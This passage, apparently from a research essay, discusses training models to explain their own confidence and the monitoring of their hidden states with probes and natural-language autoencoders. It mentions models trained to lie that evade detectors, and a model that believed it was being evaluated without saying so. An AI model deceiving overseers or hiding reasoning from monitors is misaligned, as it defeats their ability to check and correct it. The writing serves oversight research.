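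They then mixed in other training data without explanations, such as ordinary conversations or warm replies that make a model more sycophantic. As the model's behaviour changed, its explanations changed to match. In one run, the model learned answers to nonsense questions that it could not have seen before. It explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of those questions and on 79.8% of similar new ones, though no explanation in its training data covered either set.

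This seems to be because the explanation reuses much of the computation that produces the answer, so it changes when the answer does. In activation patching experiments, changes to hidden states that altered the model's answer also altered its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

In all of these runs, explanation training continued alongside the other training, so they don't show what happens after it stops. They do suggest that a developer could maintain a confidence report with little extra work by mixing a fixed set of old confidence examples into each later stage. The old examples would have to remain mostly accurate. When Guo and colleagues varied the share of labels that matched the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared at 70% but not at 60%. Later training that greatly improves accuracy would make many old confidence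 labels wrong, and a developer would then need to generate new ones.

### Cheap reports and privileged access

Customers, outside auditors and regulators often can't access a model's weights, but they can still ask the model how confident it is. The belief ratings in Asad and colleagues' study required only a text interface. A probe requires hidden states and labelled examples, and it has to be refitted after updates. It can also fail when the behaviour has a different cause. Asad and colleagues cite work in which detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities performed much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

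The argument for monitoring a model's internals is that its text may contain less and less of what an overseer needs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers have become more concerned about this as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model's confidence reports can still be accurate, but overseers have less written reasoning to check them against.

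Newer tools translate hidden states into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns a hidden state into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. With a probe, auditors would have had to choose that belief as a target in advance.

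However, the reward doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their audit findings with independent methods. The tool is also trained on the hidden states of one model, so later training of that model could make the tool out of date, as it does with probes.

Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect hidden states directly has become more urgent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. A developer with full access can monitor both the model's reports and its hidden states, and send an answer to a reviewer when either raises doubt. A random check of accepted answers depends on neither, so it can expose errors that both miss,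 if the reviewer can recognize them.
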